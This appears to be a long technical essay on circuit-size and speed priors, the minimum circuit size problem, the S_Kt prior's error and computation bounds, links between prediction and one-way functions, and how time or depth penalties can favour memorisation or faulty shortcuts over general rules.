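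Adding two 32-bit numbers shows what this does to a loop. At each position, the schoolbook method combines two digits and an incoming carry into a sum digit and an outgoing carry. This takes two XOR blocks of four gates each, plus an OR gate that joins an AND gate from each block to produce the outgoing carry, making nine gates. The lowest position has no incoming carry and needs only four gates, so the whole circuit has 4 + 31 × 9 = 283 gates.

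A program for the same task contains the instructions for one position and repeats them 32 times. For 64-bit numbers the instructions stay the same and the number of repetitions doubles, so the longer running time adds just 1 to the program's Kt score. The circuit grows to 571 gates. Specifying each gate's type and wires takes about 5,200 bits for the 32-bit circuit and 11,700 for the 64-bit one. Gate count includes the instructions again for every repetition, whereas Kt includes them once and adds the logarithm of the running time.

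Ranking programs by circuit size can reverse their order under Kt. Of the three programs compared under Kt, B (120 bits and 2^20 steps) ranked far ahead of the stored table C (1,000 bits and 2^10 steps). When the programs are unrolled into circuits, B has about 21 million gates and C about 10,000, so C ranks first unless someone finds a much smaller circuit for B.

Circuit size and program length agree best when a computation uses each of its instructions only a few times. Jacot (2026) states in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* that choosing the smallest circuit that fits the data is worse than choosing the shortest program mainly on tasks where the running time is much larger than the description length. Long loops are the obvious example. For a rule with many separate parts that each run once, the two measures are about the same.

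### Turning gate counts into a prior

A learner may not want to commit itself to 30 gates in advance. It can instead give every circuit h a weight P(h), as long as the weights add up to at most 1, and allow each circuit a share δ × P(h) of the total risk of failure. The same derivation then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every circuit that fits the m examples satisfies

error of h ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / m

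The sum of the weights matters here because it keeps the total risk below δ. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger remarks that circuit size yields "an integrable distribution all on its own", while running time on a Turing machine does not. Weights are integrable if their total is finite, and dividing them by that total then turns them into probabilities. Weights based on running time alone have an infinite total because infinitely many programs can finish in the same number of steps, differing only in code they never reach.

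If each circuit with s gates gets a weight of 2^(−s), the weights add up to infinity, because the number of circuits with s gates, though finite, grows faster than the weights shrink. This is true even if we count only circuits in which every gate after the first is an AND or an OR that joins the previous gate to some other wire. With 20 inputs, there are 40 options for the second gate, 42 for the third and two more for each gate after that. Each additional gate therefore multiplies the number of circuits by at least 40 but only halves the weight of each. The total is still infinite with a base larger than 2, because the number of options per gate eventually exceeds any fixed base.

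Giving the weight 2^(−s) to functions instead of circuits, with s the size of each function's smallest circuit, makes the total weight finite but produces a poor prior. The total would be finite with any weights, because there are only 2^(2^n) functions of n bits. Any function of 20 bits can be built with fewer than 300,000 gates by splitting on one input bit at a time and reusing the pieces that recur. The 2^1,048,576 functions therefore have a total weight of more than 2^748,000, nearly all of it on functions without a pattern. A learner with this prior would have to see more than 748,000 of the 1,048,576 inputs before a 30-gate rule outweighed the other functions that still fit.

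Weights based on code length avoid both problems. For a circuit with s gates, take

P(h) = 1/(s(s+1)) × (3(s+n)²)^(−s)

There are at most (3(s+n)²)^s circuits of this size, so their total weight is at most 1/(s(s+1)), which sums to 1 over all sizes. A circuit with 30 gates and 20 inputs has a weight of about 2^(−396). Of the 396 bits, 386 specify the gates and 10 specify the number of gates. For such a circuit, the new bound requires 2,776 examples instead of 2,707, an increase of 69 that comes from leaving the size open.

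Hubinger explains his remark by saying that the number of gates "is a type of description length". This is nearly right. A circuit-size prior needs no separate simplicity term if each gate is counted as about 2 log₂(s+n) bits instead of one.

He also argues that a circuit-size prior has no trade-off to tune, unlike priors that combine program length with running time. But requiring the weights to have a finite sum sets only a minimum penalty per gate. Squaring every weight doubles that penalty and keeps the sum finite. The circuits stay in the same order, but the learner becomes much more confident in the smaller ones, and its predictions change wherever many larger circuits together outweigh a small one.

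### The minimum circuit size problem

The Occam bound assumes that the learner can find a small circuit that fits the data, but trying all 10^116 candidates is infeasible. Computer scientists study the difficulty of this search through the minimum circuit size problem (MCSP). Its input is a complete truth table and a number s, and the question is whether some circuit of at most s gates computes the table. In the partial version, some of the table's entries are missing, so the input is a set of labelled examples like a learner's. The three known cases that fit both OR and XOR are a small instance, and for s = 1 the answer is yes because a single OR gate fits them.

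Both versions belong to NP, the class of problems for which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. According to Jacot, interest in MCSP began in 1950s Russia, where it was a typical example of a problem that seems to require trying every possibility. Levin wanted to prove that MCSP is NP-complete but did not succeed. If it is NP-complete, a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

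Shuichi Hirahara has since proved that the partial version is NP-hard, using a randomised reduction. So unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no fast method can tell for every set of examples whether a circuit of a given size fits. This is a worst-case result, and the data that people actually collect might be easier. Complexity theorists have also proved NP-hardness for functions with several outputs and for circuits restricted to an OR of ANDs. The question is still open for complete tables with one output and ordinary circuits.

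The stronger evidence that MCSP is hard comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom function has a secret key and is easy to compute, but no efficient test can tell it apart from a random function. Suppose a circuit of 30,000 gates computes such a function, and we fix all but 20 of its input bits and write out the truth table. Given this table and a limit of 33,000 gates, an algorithm for MCSP would output yes. Given a random table, it would output no, except with a probability below 2^(−5,500), by the count that gave Shannon's bound. A fast algorithm for MCSP would therefore distinguish the two, which no efficient test can do if the function is pseudorandom. The table stays manageable for larger circuits, because the number of free bits only has to grow with the logarithm of the circuit's size. This is why Murray and Williams (2017), in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*,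 consider a fast algorithm for MCSP very unlikely, even though no one has shown the problem to be NP-hard.

Pseudorandom functions also limit learning directly. If an efficient learner could use examples to predict such a function on new inputs, it would reveal that the function was not random, since no one can predict the unseen values of a random function better than by guessing. This holds whatever form the prediction takes, so accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest does not remove the obstacle. Goldberg and colleagues accordingly describe learning unrestricted polynomial-size circuits as intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

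They also survey results in the opposite direction. An efficient test that rejects every truth table with a small circuit and accepts at least half of all tables can be enough to build a learning algorithm. This is surprising because the test only has to detect that a table has structure, whereas a learner has to produce a rule. It means that a fast algorithm for MCSP would help with learning as well as code-breaking.

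For narrower classes the search can be easy. A linear threshold function gives each input bit a numerical weight and outputs 1 when the weighted sum passes a threshold. There are fewer than 2^400 such functions of 20 bits, so by the Occam bound about 2,800 examples are enough, almost the same number as for 30-gate circuits. But linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, takes only polynomial time to find a threshold function that fits the examples. Two classes of nearly equal size can therefore need about the same number of examples but very different amounts of computation.

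### What was still open in December 2026

NP-hardness has been so difficult to prove for complete tables because the usual kind of proof would also produce specific functions that provably need many gates. Such a proof would translate logical formulas into truth tables, so that formulas with a solution become tables with small circuits and formulas without one become tables that need large circuits. Shannon's argument shows that functions needing many gates are common, but it does not identify one. For explicit functions in NP, the best lower bound that Carmosino and colleagues cite is about 5n gates.

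Murray and Williams made this obstacle precise for the most common kind of reduction. A proof that MCSP is NP-complete using such a reduction would also separate the complexity classes EXP and ZPP, which no one knows how to do. Hirahara and Watanabe, in *Limits of Minimum Circuit Size Problem as Oracle*, found similar obstacles for more flexible reductions that would work just as well if circuits had extra kinds of gates. Neither result suggests that MCSP is easy. Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* shows that the problem becomes as hard as SAT, the original NP-complete problem about logical formulas, when circuits may also look up values of a fixed random function. Ilango regards this as the strongest evidence so far that MCSP is NP-complete.

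Several AI-produced proofs in late 2026 changed what is known about related problems. On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, has no subexponential algorithm. Hundreds of papers relied on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The proof has a computer-checked version in the language Lean, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The new algorithm is still slower than polynomial time.

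The refutation removes one line of evidence about small circuits. In 2020 Ilango showed that if the hypothesis was true, the partial version of MCSP had no fast algorithm. Carmosino and colleagues were looking for a way to extend that argument to complete tables. Ilango's reduction is still valid, but it no longer implies that the partial version is hard. Hirahara's proof for the partial version is unaffected because it did not use the hypothesis.

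Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that an OpenAI preprint of 24 November about matrix multiplication gives a lower bound for an explicit function, checking whether a list contains any duplicates. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, a circuit for this task needs at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a, whereas earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. The Lean version of the preprint does not fully cover the proof of this bound. The new bound is still very far below the 2^n/n gates that a typical function needs, and below the faster-than-polynomial growth that theorists expect for NP-complete problems.

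In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI also separately proved that VP differs from VNP, with Lean versions of both proofs. VP versus VNP is the counterpart of P versus NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. РБК-Украина's *Прорыв после 47 лет поисков* describes P versus NP itself as unsolved. Because MCSP belongs to NP, proving outright that it has no polynomial-time algorithm would also settle P versus NP, so no one has done that yet. As of early December 2026, no one had found a fast algorithm for MCSP or proved that it is NP-complete.

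## How well speed priors predict and how hard they are to compute, 2016 to 2026

A learner can use the Occam bound to work out how many examples it needs before it can trust a small circuit. Speed priors had no comparable guarantee for many years. Schmidhuber (2002) bounded the expected loss of predictions made with his speed prior, but only for data from a process that satisfies his postulate about computing time. He also proved that the prior is computable, but did not estimate how long the computation takes. In 2016, Filan and colleagues studied both how well the prior predicts and how long it takes to compute. They also proposed a new speed prior, for which they proved better bounds on prediction but worse bounds on computing time.

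### Charging for length once

The new prior builds Levin's Kt directly into Solomonoff's formula. Each program keeps its Solomonoff weight, divided by its running time:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), over all programs p that print x

A program's weight is therefore 2 to the power of minus its Kt score. Schmidhuber's prior S charges for length twice. In the same form, and up to a constant factor, it is

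S(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

The two formulas differ only in the factor 2 in front of |p|. S therefore ranks A first among the three programs compared earlier, while S_Kt ranks B first, as Kt does.

Schmidhuber had proved two properties of S that make it a speed prior, and S_Kt has both. One is that the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t. Every program p for such a string takes more than t steps, so it contributes less than 2^(−|p|)/t, and the terms 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1.

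The other property is that programs much slower than the fastest one lose their share of the weight as the sequence grows, by the same argument as for S. Filan and colleagues knew of no other distributions with both properties.

### Errors on sequences without randomness

Suppose a predictor always chooses the bit that S_Kt makes more likely, and the data come from a program p that prints the first n bits in t steps. The formula then gives S_Kt(x) a value of at least 2^(−|p|)/t. Whenever the predictor is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most one half, so each error at least halves S_Kt(x). After E errors S_Kt(x) is at most 2^(−E), and therefore

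E ≤ |p| + log t

The number of errors is at most the program's Kt score. For S, the same argument gives a bound of 2|p| + log t. Filan and colleagues derive these bounds, up to constant factors, from a more general theorem. If t is polynomial in n, log t grows only in proportion to log n.

For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps to print n bits, S_Kt makes at most 139 errors in the first million bits and at most 179 in the first trillion. The limits for S are 239 and 279. Solomonoff's prior makes at most 100 errors on a sequence of any length, because it does not penalise running time.

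If the only program for a sequence takes 2^n steps to print n bits, log t equals n and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Losing the guarantee for these slow sequences is the tradeoff for making a speed prior computable.

### Extra loss on random data

Many sources are partly random. If a coin produces a 1 with probability 0.9, even a predictor that knows this probability will be wrong on about 100,000 of a million tosses. A predictor that doesn't know the probability should therefore be judged by how much worse it does than one that knows it.

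The theorem for S_Kt covers every distribution μ whose probabilities some program can calculate in polynomial time, at least to within a constant factor. It also allows any loss between 0 and 1 for each prediction, so some mistakes can cost more than others. If L is the expected total loss of a predictor that knows μ, then

extra loss ≤ 2D + 2√(L × D)

Here D is the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)), which measures how much less probability S_Kt gives the data than μ does. Filan and colleagues prove that D grows at most in proportion to log n. Since L is at most n, the extra loss is at most of order √(n log n), so the extra loss per observation shrinks to zero.

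If D is 100 after a million tosses of the biased coin, the predictor makes at most about 6,500 extra errors, compared with the 100,000 that no predictor can avoid. If D has risen to 150 after a trillion tosses, the limit is about 7.7 million extra errors, compared with 100 billion unavoidable ones. The constants depend on the source, so the theorem does not give a single limit for all sources.

To show that D stays small, Filan and colleagues construct a program that prints x. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment for each possible sequence of n bits, with each segment's length equal to its sequence's probability. The program consists of a decoder and a binary number that lies inside the segment for x. Identifying a segment of length μ(x) takes about log(1/μ(x)) bits, or about 469,000 bits for a typical million tosses of the biased coin. The decoder finds the right segment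 one bit at a time by calculating the probabilities of both possible next bits, which takes polynomial time in total. S_Kt(x) is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n whose logarithm is of order log n.

### Why the proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior

Under S, the length of the decoder's binary number counts twice, so the same construction only shows that S(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. For the million tosses, this lower bound is about 2^(−938,000), while μ assigns 2^(−469,000). The bound on D now includes the entropy of the data, about 0.469 bits per toss, so it grows in proportion to n. The theorem then allows an extra loss proportional to n, so it gives no useful guarantee.

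A predictor with a gap that large may learn nothing. For example, a predictor that treats every sequence as fair coin tosses gives each sequence of length n the probability 2^(−n). That is at least μ(x)/2^n for any source μ, yet its predictions never improve with more data.

Filan and colleagues suspect that no such bound holds for S on random data, although the failure of the proof does not show that S predicts badly. A rough calculation supports their suspicion. If S(x) behaves like μ(x)², S treats a 1 on the next toss as 81 times as likely as a 0, rather than 9 times, so it puts the probability of a 1 at 98.8% instead of 90%. This error is harmless if the predictor only has to name the likelier bit. But suppose it can raise an alarm before each toss, with a loss of 0.05 for a false alarm and a loss of 1 for a 0 without an alarm. Under the true probabilities, it should raise the alarm every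 time, because the average loss is 0.045 with an alarm and 0.1 without one. A predictor using S puts the probability of a 0 at only 1.2%, so it never raises the alarm and loses an extra 0.055 per toss on average for as long as it runs.

The calculation assumes that decoders of this kind supply nearly all the weight of S, so it is not a proof. No one appears to have published an answer by December 2026. The issue does not arise for sequences without randomness. One program of fixed length prints the whole sequence, so counting its length twice adds only a constant to the number of errors.

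### How long the priors take to compute

The method for computing both priors is to run the phases of Schmidhuber's FAST procedure and add up the contributions found so far, until the missing part is too small to matter. Filan and colleagues derive these upper limits on the time it takes to come within any fixed percentage of the true value for a string of n bits:

| | S_Kt | Schmidhuber's S |
|---|---|---|
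| Any string | Doubly exponential, 2^(2^O(n)) | Exponential, 2^O(n) |
| Strings from a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | Exponential in a polynomial of n | Polynomial |

Here O(n) stands for at most a constant times n.

S is faster to compute than S_Kt because it counts program length twice, which also makes it harder to analyse. Long programs therefore matter very little, and everything FAST finds after phase k adds at most 2^(−k) to S(x). Under S_Kt, long programs that finish quickly can still add up. There may be 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits that each take only k + 1 steps, and together they contribute 1/(k + 1). The part of S_Kt(x) still missing after k phases may then be as large as 2/(k + 1). Reducing it to one millionth can take two million phases, the last with about 2^2,000,000 steps, whereas 20 phases are enough for S.

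These limits apply to one method, and a better method might narrow the gap between the two priors. Filan and colleagues leave open how far the limits can be lowered.

If a program p prints the first n bits of a sequence, x, in f(n) steps, then S(x) is at least 2^(−2|p|)/f(n). About 2|p| + log f(n) phases are then enough to compute S(x), and they take roughly 2^(2|p|) × f(n) × log n steps in total. Predicting the next bit also requires computing S for the continuation that does not occur. This takes only polynomially longer, because a slightly longer program can run p until it has printed n bits and then print the wrong bit.

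"Polynomial" refers only to the growth with n. For a 100-bit program, the factor 2^(2|p|) is 2^200, about 10^60, so the calculation is as impractical as Levin search with programs of that length.

### A sequence that defeats any fast version

Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on every string, even approximately. To prove this for S_Kt, suppose some algorithm approximated it in polynomial time. Then a polynomial-time program could use that algorithm to build the kind of sequence Putnam built against computable predictors, in which each bit is the one with the lower predicted probability, or a 1 in a tie. A predictor that uses the approximation and chooses 0 in a tie would get every bit wrong. But the loss bound, which still holds for the approximation, allows only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence, so the algorithm cannot exist. For example, if the program had 1,000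 bits and took n^5 steps, the bound would allow at most about 1,100 errors in the first million bits, but the predictor would make a million. A similar argument works for S, because predicting with S also gives few errors on polynomial-time sequences.

This does not conflict with the polynomial entry in the table. One can still build a sequence against S itself, but doing so takes more than polynomial time, so the faster limit does not apply to that sequence.

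Filan and colleagues point out that the speed priors predict every polynomial-time sequence but cannot be computed in polynomial time, just as Solomonoff's prior predicts every computable sequence but is not computable. Sterkenburg concludes that if prediction methods have to be computable, none of them can be universal.

Vladimir Vovk avoided the difficulty in 1989 by fixing a time limit in advance. His method covers distributions whose probabilities a program can calculate for n bits within γ(n) steps while reading only α(n) bits of its own text. If γ is polynomial, α is logarithmic, and both are easy to compute, a single polynomial-time predictor learns all of these distributions.

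Someone has to choose the limits, and a predictor built for sources that take n² steps has no guarantee for a source that takes n³ steps, including a sequence designed to make that predictor fail. S_Kt covers sources with any polynomial running time, without anyone having to choose the polynomial, but it takes far longer to compute.

### One-way functions

Vovk's example suggests that a predictor might succeed if it had more time than the source. The adversarial sequence does not rule this out, because building it always takes longer than running the predictor. But both Vovk's method and the fast calculation of S rely on short programs. The programs for Vovk's sources can be only about log n bits long, and the time to compute S grows as 2^(2|p|). A practical method would need to run in time polynomial in the program's length as well, and cryptography gives a strong reason to think no such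 method exists.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes, since no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A short, fast program can pick two random 1,000-bit primes, print their product and then print the smaller prime. The product determines the remaining bits, but predicting them means factoring it. S_Kt would learn to predict them, because the argument for its loss bound requires only a program that turns random bits into data quickly. An efficient way to compute S_Kt on this source would therefore factor large numbers. The same construction works with any one-way function.

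In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin also connected the two problems in the opposite direction. If one-way functions do not exist, efficient prediction is possible for every source that a fast program can sample. Hirahara and Nanashima note that Impagliazzo and Levin gave only the high-level ideas, without formal statements. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a precise version. A program M turns random bits r into an output y, and an algorithm N is given y and must return random bits r′ that could have produced it. N succeeds if the pairs (r′, y) have nearly the same distribution as (r, y). Such an N exists for every M, at infinitely many input lengths, exactly when one-way functions do not exist. Impagliazzo and Levin called this task universal extrapolation.

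N can be used for prediction if M treats its random bits as a program and runs that program for a limited time. Given the data so far, N returns a random program that would have printed them, with each possible program having roughly the correct conditional probability. Running this program a little longer predicts what comes next.

Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, a measure of how compressible x is. According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when K^t is "mildly" hard to compute on average for polynomial t, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets it wrong on a small but not negligible share of strings. One direction of the proof uses a function that takes an ℓ-bit program and returns ℓ together with the string the program prints within t steps. Reversing this function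 for x and ℓ means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints x within t steps, and K^t(x) is the smallest ℓ for which this succeeds.

No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. But secure encryption depends on them, so anyone who trusts current cryptography should expect efficient universal prediction to be impossible. Goldberg and colleagues order five learning tasks so that each is possible if the one above it is, with efficient universal prediction at the top. The lowest task only requires doing slightly better than guessing, on average, when a fast program chooses both the circuit and its inputs, but even that is impossible if one-way functions exist. They add that this does not contradict the practical success of machine learning, because the methods in use are not known to work for every small circuit.

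### Prediction in a world without cryptography

Complexity theorists have also found prediction methods that would work if the cryptographic assumption were false. Impagliazzo used the name Pessiland for a possible world in which typical NP problems are hard but one-way functions do not exist, so people have neither fast algorithms for these problems nor secure codes. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) showed that strong learning algorithms would still exist in such a world. One of them learns distributions that change in response to earlier events. Unlike Naor and Rothblum's earlier algorithm for this task, it does not need to know the underlying distributions.

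The methods available at that point could still be slow. Goldberg and colleagues explain why with a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's prior. Toss t coins, treat the result as a program, run it for t steps, and let Q_t(x) be the probability that it prints x. The computational depth of x is

log(1/Q_t(x)) − K(x)

A string is deep if some short program outputs it but no short program does so within the time limit. The known way to sample a continuation of a string takes time exponential in the string's depth. Data from an s-bit program can have depth of order s, so sampling a continuation of data from a 1,000-bit program might take something like 2^1,000 steps.

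Hirahara and Nanashima, in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, avoided this exponential running time under a stronger assumption, that an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Their method extrapolates data from any unknown program that runs for t steps, in time polynomial in t. It divides the data into blocks, and completed blocks serve as "advice", which programs can read without penalty. A program has to reproduce only the part of the current block already seen, called the "context", before it can predict the next symbol.

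In Goldberg and colleagues' simplified analysis, the assumption implies that the depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier blocks as advice, add up to at most order s, plus order log t for each block. Once there are about s/log t blocks, the average depth is of order log t. The sampling method takes time exponential in a block's depth, so it runs in time polynomial in t on most blocks. On the few where it takes longer, the algorithm can stop and give no prediction.

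The blocks must also be long enough for the predictions to be accurate. Suppose the predicted distribution has to be within ε of the true one, except at a fraction δ of positions. Each block then needs about log t/(ε²δ) symbols, and multiplying by the number of blocks gives a total of s/(ε²δ). With s = 1,000 and both ε and δ equal to 0.1, that is about a million symbols, ignoring constants.

The running time in this version is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ, so it rises steeply as δ shrinks. Hirahara and Nanashima's full theorem keeps the running time polynomial in 1/δ, but it requires about n²s/(ε^6 δ^5) symbols of n bits each. With one-bit symbols and the same values as before, that is about 10^14 symbols. Goldberg and colleagues list reducing the number of symbols to about s/(ε²δ) as an open problem.

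The theorem's assumption would rule out one-way functions. Hirahara and Nanashima note that the assumption would be true if NP problems were easy on average. It is not known whether the converse holds, so estimating how far data can be compressed might be easy even if other NP problems are not.

### Sampling from the distribution without computing it

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses a time-bounded universal distribution in a way that does not require breaking cryptography. The learner sees an item X, such as a number, and predicts a label that depends on X through some fixed unknown rule, rather than predicting the data themselves.

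The rule might be a threshold that labels numbers above an unknown cut-off 1 and the rest 0. Thresholds are easy to learn if the numbers are independent draws from one distribution. But an adversary can keep choosing numbers from the gap between the known 0s and the known 1s, so the learner does no better than guessing. Voitovych and colleagues consider a case in between, where the numbers can depend on each other in complicated ways but come from an unknown process that some program can sample within a known polynomial time limit.

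For each such limit, they construct a single distribution that can stand in for every process within the limit. If the shortest program that samples a process within the limit has length K, the distribution gives every sequence at least 1/(K² × 2^K) times the probability that the process gives it, up to a constant factor. The learner uses samples from this distribution, which are fast to draw, though their probabilities may be slow to calculate.

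1. Draw a pool of artificial items from the universal distribution.
2. List every way in which a rule from the allowed class could label the pool, and build one candidate rule from each labelling. A pool of N numbers has only N + 1 possible threshold labellings.
3. As real items arrive, predict with a candidate chosen at random according to its weight, and lower the weight of every candidate that turns out to be wrong.

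The pool works because anything likely under the real process also has some chance of appearing in it. How many candidates there are depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. After T items, the expected number of errors is at most of order

d log T + d × K² × 2^K

The running time is polynomial in T and in the process's time limit if d is fixed and the learner can quickly find a rule in the class that fits given labels. So the learner can label items well without being able to predict which items come next.

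The exponential dependence on program length K is now in the number of errors instead of the running time. For thresholds, the second term is about 400 million with a 20-bit program and about 10^34 with a 100-bit program, so the guarantee is useless for any data set of realistic size. Voitovych and colleagues mention another algorithm for which this term is only d × K, or 100 for the longer program, but its running time is exponential in T. The learner, like Vovk's method, needs a time limit in advance.

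The results require the true rule to belong to the allowed class. If it does not, any learner that only draws complete sequences from a simulator makes a number of extra errors proportional to T for some processes and rules, even when the simulator is exact and the class consists of thresholds.

The problem disappears if the learner can sample continuations of the data it has already seen. The learner then makes at most on the order of √(dT(1 + D)) more errors than the best rule in the class, where D measures how far the simulator is from the true process. For the universal distribution, however, sampling continuations is again the extrapolation problem, which is hard if one-way functions exist. Sampling is feasible for some narrower families of processes, such as linear systems in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state plus random noise. Voitovych and colleagues can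 sample continuations of these systems efficiently without knowing the matrix, as long as its entries are bounded and the system does not grow exponentially.

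## How a penalty on time can favour memorising over generalising

The error bounds for S_Kt depend on its penalty on program length as well as time. If only time is penalised, nothing pushes a learner towards finding a rule, because it can store the training answers and look them up. Charlie Steiner made this objection in a comment on cousin_it's *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018), a forum post about predicting which mathematical statements have proofs. Steiner wrote that judging models only by speed "lands you with a lookup table that stores the results you want".

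Hubinger repeated the objection in 2022 in *Musings on the Speed Prior* and added two other ways a model can save time by leaving out what training did not require. He uses "speed prior" for penalties on running time, circuit size and circuit depth. One commenter complained that this mixes up different things, and the difference matters for the lookup table.

Steiner was not sure how fast a table can be. A program that scans a list of N answers from the top takes time proportional to N. A program that stores the examples as a search tree is faster, and a commenter on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) expects a pure speed prior to produce this kind of program. It reads the input one bit at a time and takes one of two branches after each bit, so with 20-bit inputs it reaches an answer after at most 20 branches, however many examples it holds.

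With 1,000 random examples, the first 11 or so bits are usually enough to tell them apart. A tree that stops there is faster than any rule that has to read all 20 bits. For a new input, it returns the answer to a stored example that begins with the same bits. If the true rule is parity, that answer is no better than a random guess.

### The gates and levels of a lookup table

A program follows only one path through the tree, but a circuit needs gates for every entry. Even when the answers are already in memory, selecting one of N stored bits takes at least 2N + log N gates, according to *On Tightening The Bounds of Multiplexer* (2025).

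Suppose a circuit memorises N inputs of 20 bits whose answer is 1, and outputs 0 for everything else. For each stored input, 19 AND gates check that all 20 bits match, using the negated bit wherever the stored bit is 0. Then N − 1 OR gates combine the results, and 20 NOT gates, shared by all the entries, supply the negated bits. The total is 20N + 19 gates. *Syntactic sugar, and computing every function*, a textbook chapter on circuits, gives a looser limit of 41N because its construction uses separate NOT gates for each entry.

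If a general rule takes 1,000 gates, the table is smaller until N reaches 50, when it has 1,019 gates. The table can stay smaller for longer if its entries share gates. *Separating Circuits* (2021) uses a construction that computes every pattern of a group of input bits once, so that all entries can reuse the results. With four groups of five bits, this takes 192 AND gates, and each entry then needs only three more ANDs and an OR. With this table, the rule is smaller only from about N = 200.

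| Stored inputs | Gates, simple table | Gates, shared patterns | Depth of either table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,019 | 411 | 12 |
| 200 | 4,019 | 1,011 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 20,019 | 4,211 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,019 | 4,000,211 | 26 |

The bottom row overstates how many gates memorising needs, because a million inputs are nearly all of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. *Separating Circuits* explains Oleg Lupanov's 1958 result that any function can be computed with about as many gates as Shannon's lower bound requires. For 20 bits, that is roughly 52,000 gates, if every two-input operation counts as one gate.

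A learner can also memorise only the exceptions to a rule. In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Manfred (2015; an earlier user name of Steiner's) points out that an imperfect model fits the data exactly once a list of its mistakes is added. Suppose a crude rule of 200 gates is wrong on 1% of inputs, and correcting each mistake takes about 20 gates. The crude rule with its list is then smaller than the correct 1,000-gate rule with up to 39 mistakes, or about 3,900 examples. A circuit-size prior can therefore keep favouring partial memorisation long after it stops favouring a complete table.

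A penalty on depth gives the table a much more lasting advantage. Savage explains in *Logic Circuits* that a circuit's depth determines how long signals take to pass through it. The table has one level of NOT gates, five levels of ANDs and about log N levels of ORs, so doubling the data adds only one level. If the 1,000-gate rule is 60 levels deep, this penalty favours the table at every N. With 1,000-bit inputs, a table of a million entries needs about a billion gates but only 31 levels.

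A penalty on time still favours a very shallow rule over the table. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of returning the last bit of the input, which needs no gates, while the table gets deeper with each doubling of its entries. Parity of 20 bits has a circuit with 11 levels, so it is shallower than the table once the table stores 33 inputs. Hubinger replied that he was assuming a function whose depth grows faster than logarithmically, which he considers a mild assumption for realistic tasks. That assumption excludes some useful functions, such as parity and addition.

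### Unrolled loops and bouncing spheres

In Hubinger's second example of a bad shortcut, the learner unrolls a loop by writing out the repeated instructions one after another. This saves the time of counting the repetitions and jumping back. But if no training case needed more than eight repetitions, eight copies of the instructions fit the data, and the model fails on any case that needs a ninth.

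A circuit unrolls a loop by repeating its instructions, which is harmless if there are enough copies for every input of the given length. A penalty on depth can remove some of the copies needed for the inputs that take the most steps. Suppose a learner sees sums of 32-bit numbers in which no carry travels more than eight positions. The schoolbook method fits these sums. So do carry lookahead, which works out carries for larger and larger blocks of positions in parallel, and a version of lookahead that ignores carries from more than eight positions away.

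| Circuit | Gates | Depth | Carries it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 283 | 66 | All |
| Full lookahead | 608 | 14 | All |
| Lookahead limited to eight positions | 488 | 10 | Up to eight positions |

A depth penalty ranks the limited circuit first, even though that circuit returns 0 for 511 + 1, where the carry must travel nine positions. A gate-count penalty ranks the schoolbook circuit first, and that circuit adds all numbers correctly.

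In Hubinger's third example, a model must predict the motion of perfect spheres bouncing in a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with close neighbours. A short program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, since selecting the local pairs would take extra instructions. A fast model checks only the local pairs, so its predictions become wrong once the spheres start to mix.

With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs. If each sphere has collided with only six others in the training data, 300 checks are enough to fit that data. Each check needs its own gates in a circuit, so the local model has about 6% of the gates that the general model uses for collisions, and a circuit-size prior favours the local model even though it is wrong.

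Kt probably favours the right model. Checking 300 pairs instead of 4,950 cuts the running time by a factor of about 16, which lowers Kt by only about four bits, while a list of the 300 pairs adds thousands of bits. Kt can favour the local model only if a very short rule picks out the neighbours, for example because the spheres are numbered in order along a line.

### Varied data and the exchange rate

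In defence of speed priors, Hubinger argues that even the local model can generalise to some extent, because it should handle collisions at new positions within a region. He adds that a circuit-size prior should learn the general rule if the training data include enough mixing. He also considers it unfair to compare speed priors with Kolmogorov complexity, which no practical method can compute.

More varied data help with addition. A carry travels more than eight positions in about one in 43 random pairs of 32-bit numbers, so 300 random sums would almost certainly rule out the limited circuit. But a 12-level circuit that handles carries of up to 16 positions fails on only about one random pair in 16,000. It would probably fit all 300 sums, and a depth penalty would favour it over full lookahead. The circuit would get nearly all new random sums right, but it returns 0 for 131,071 + 1.

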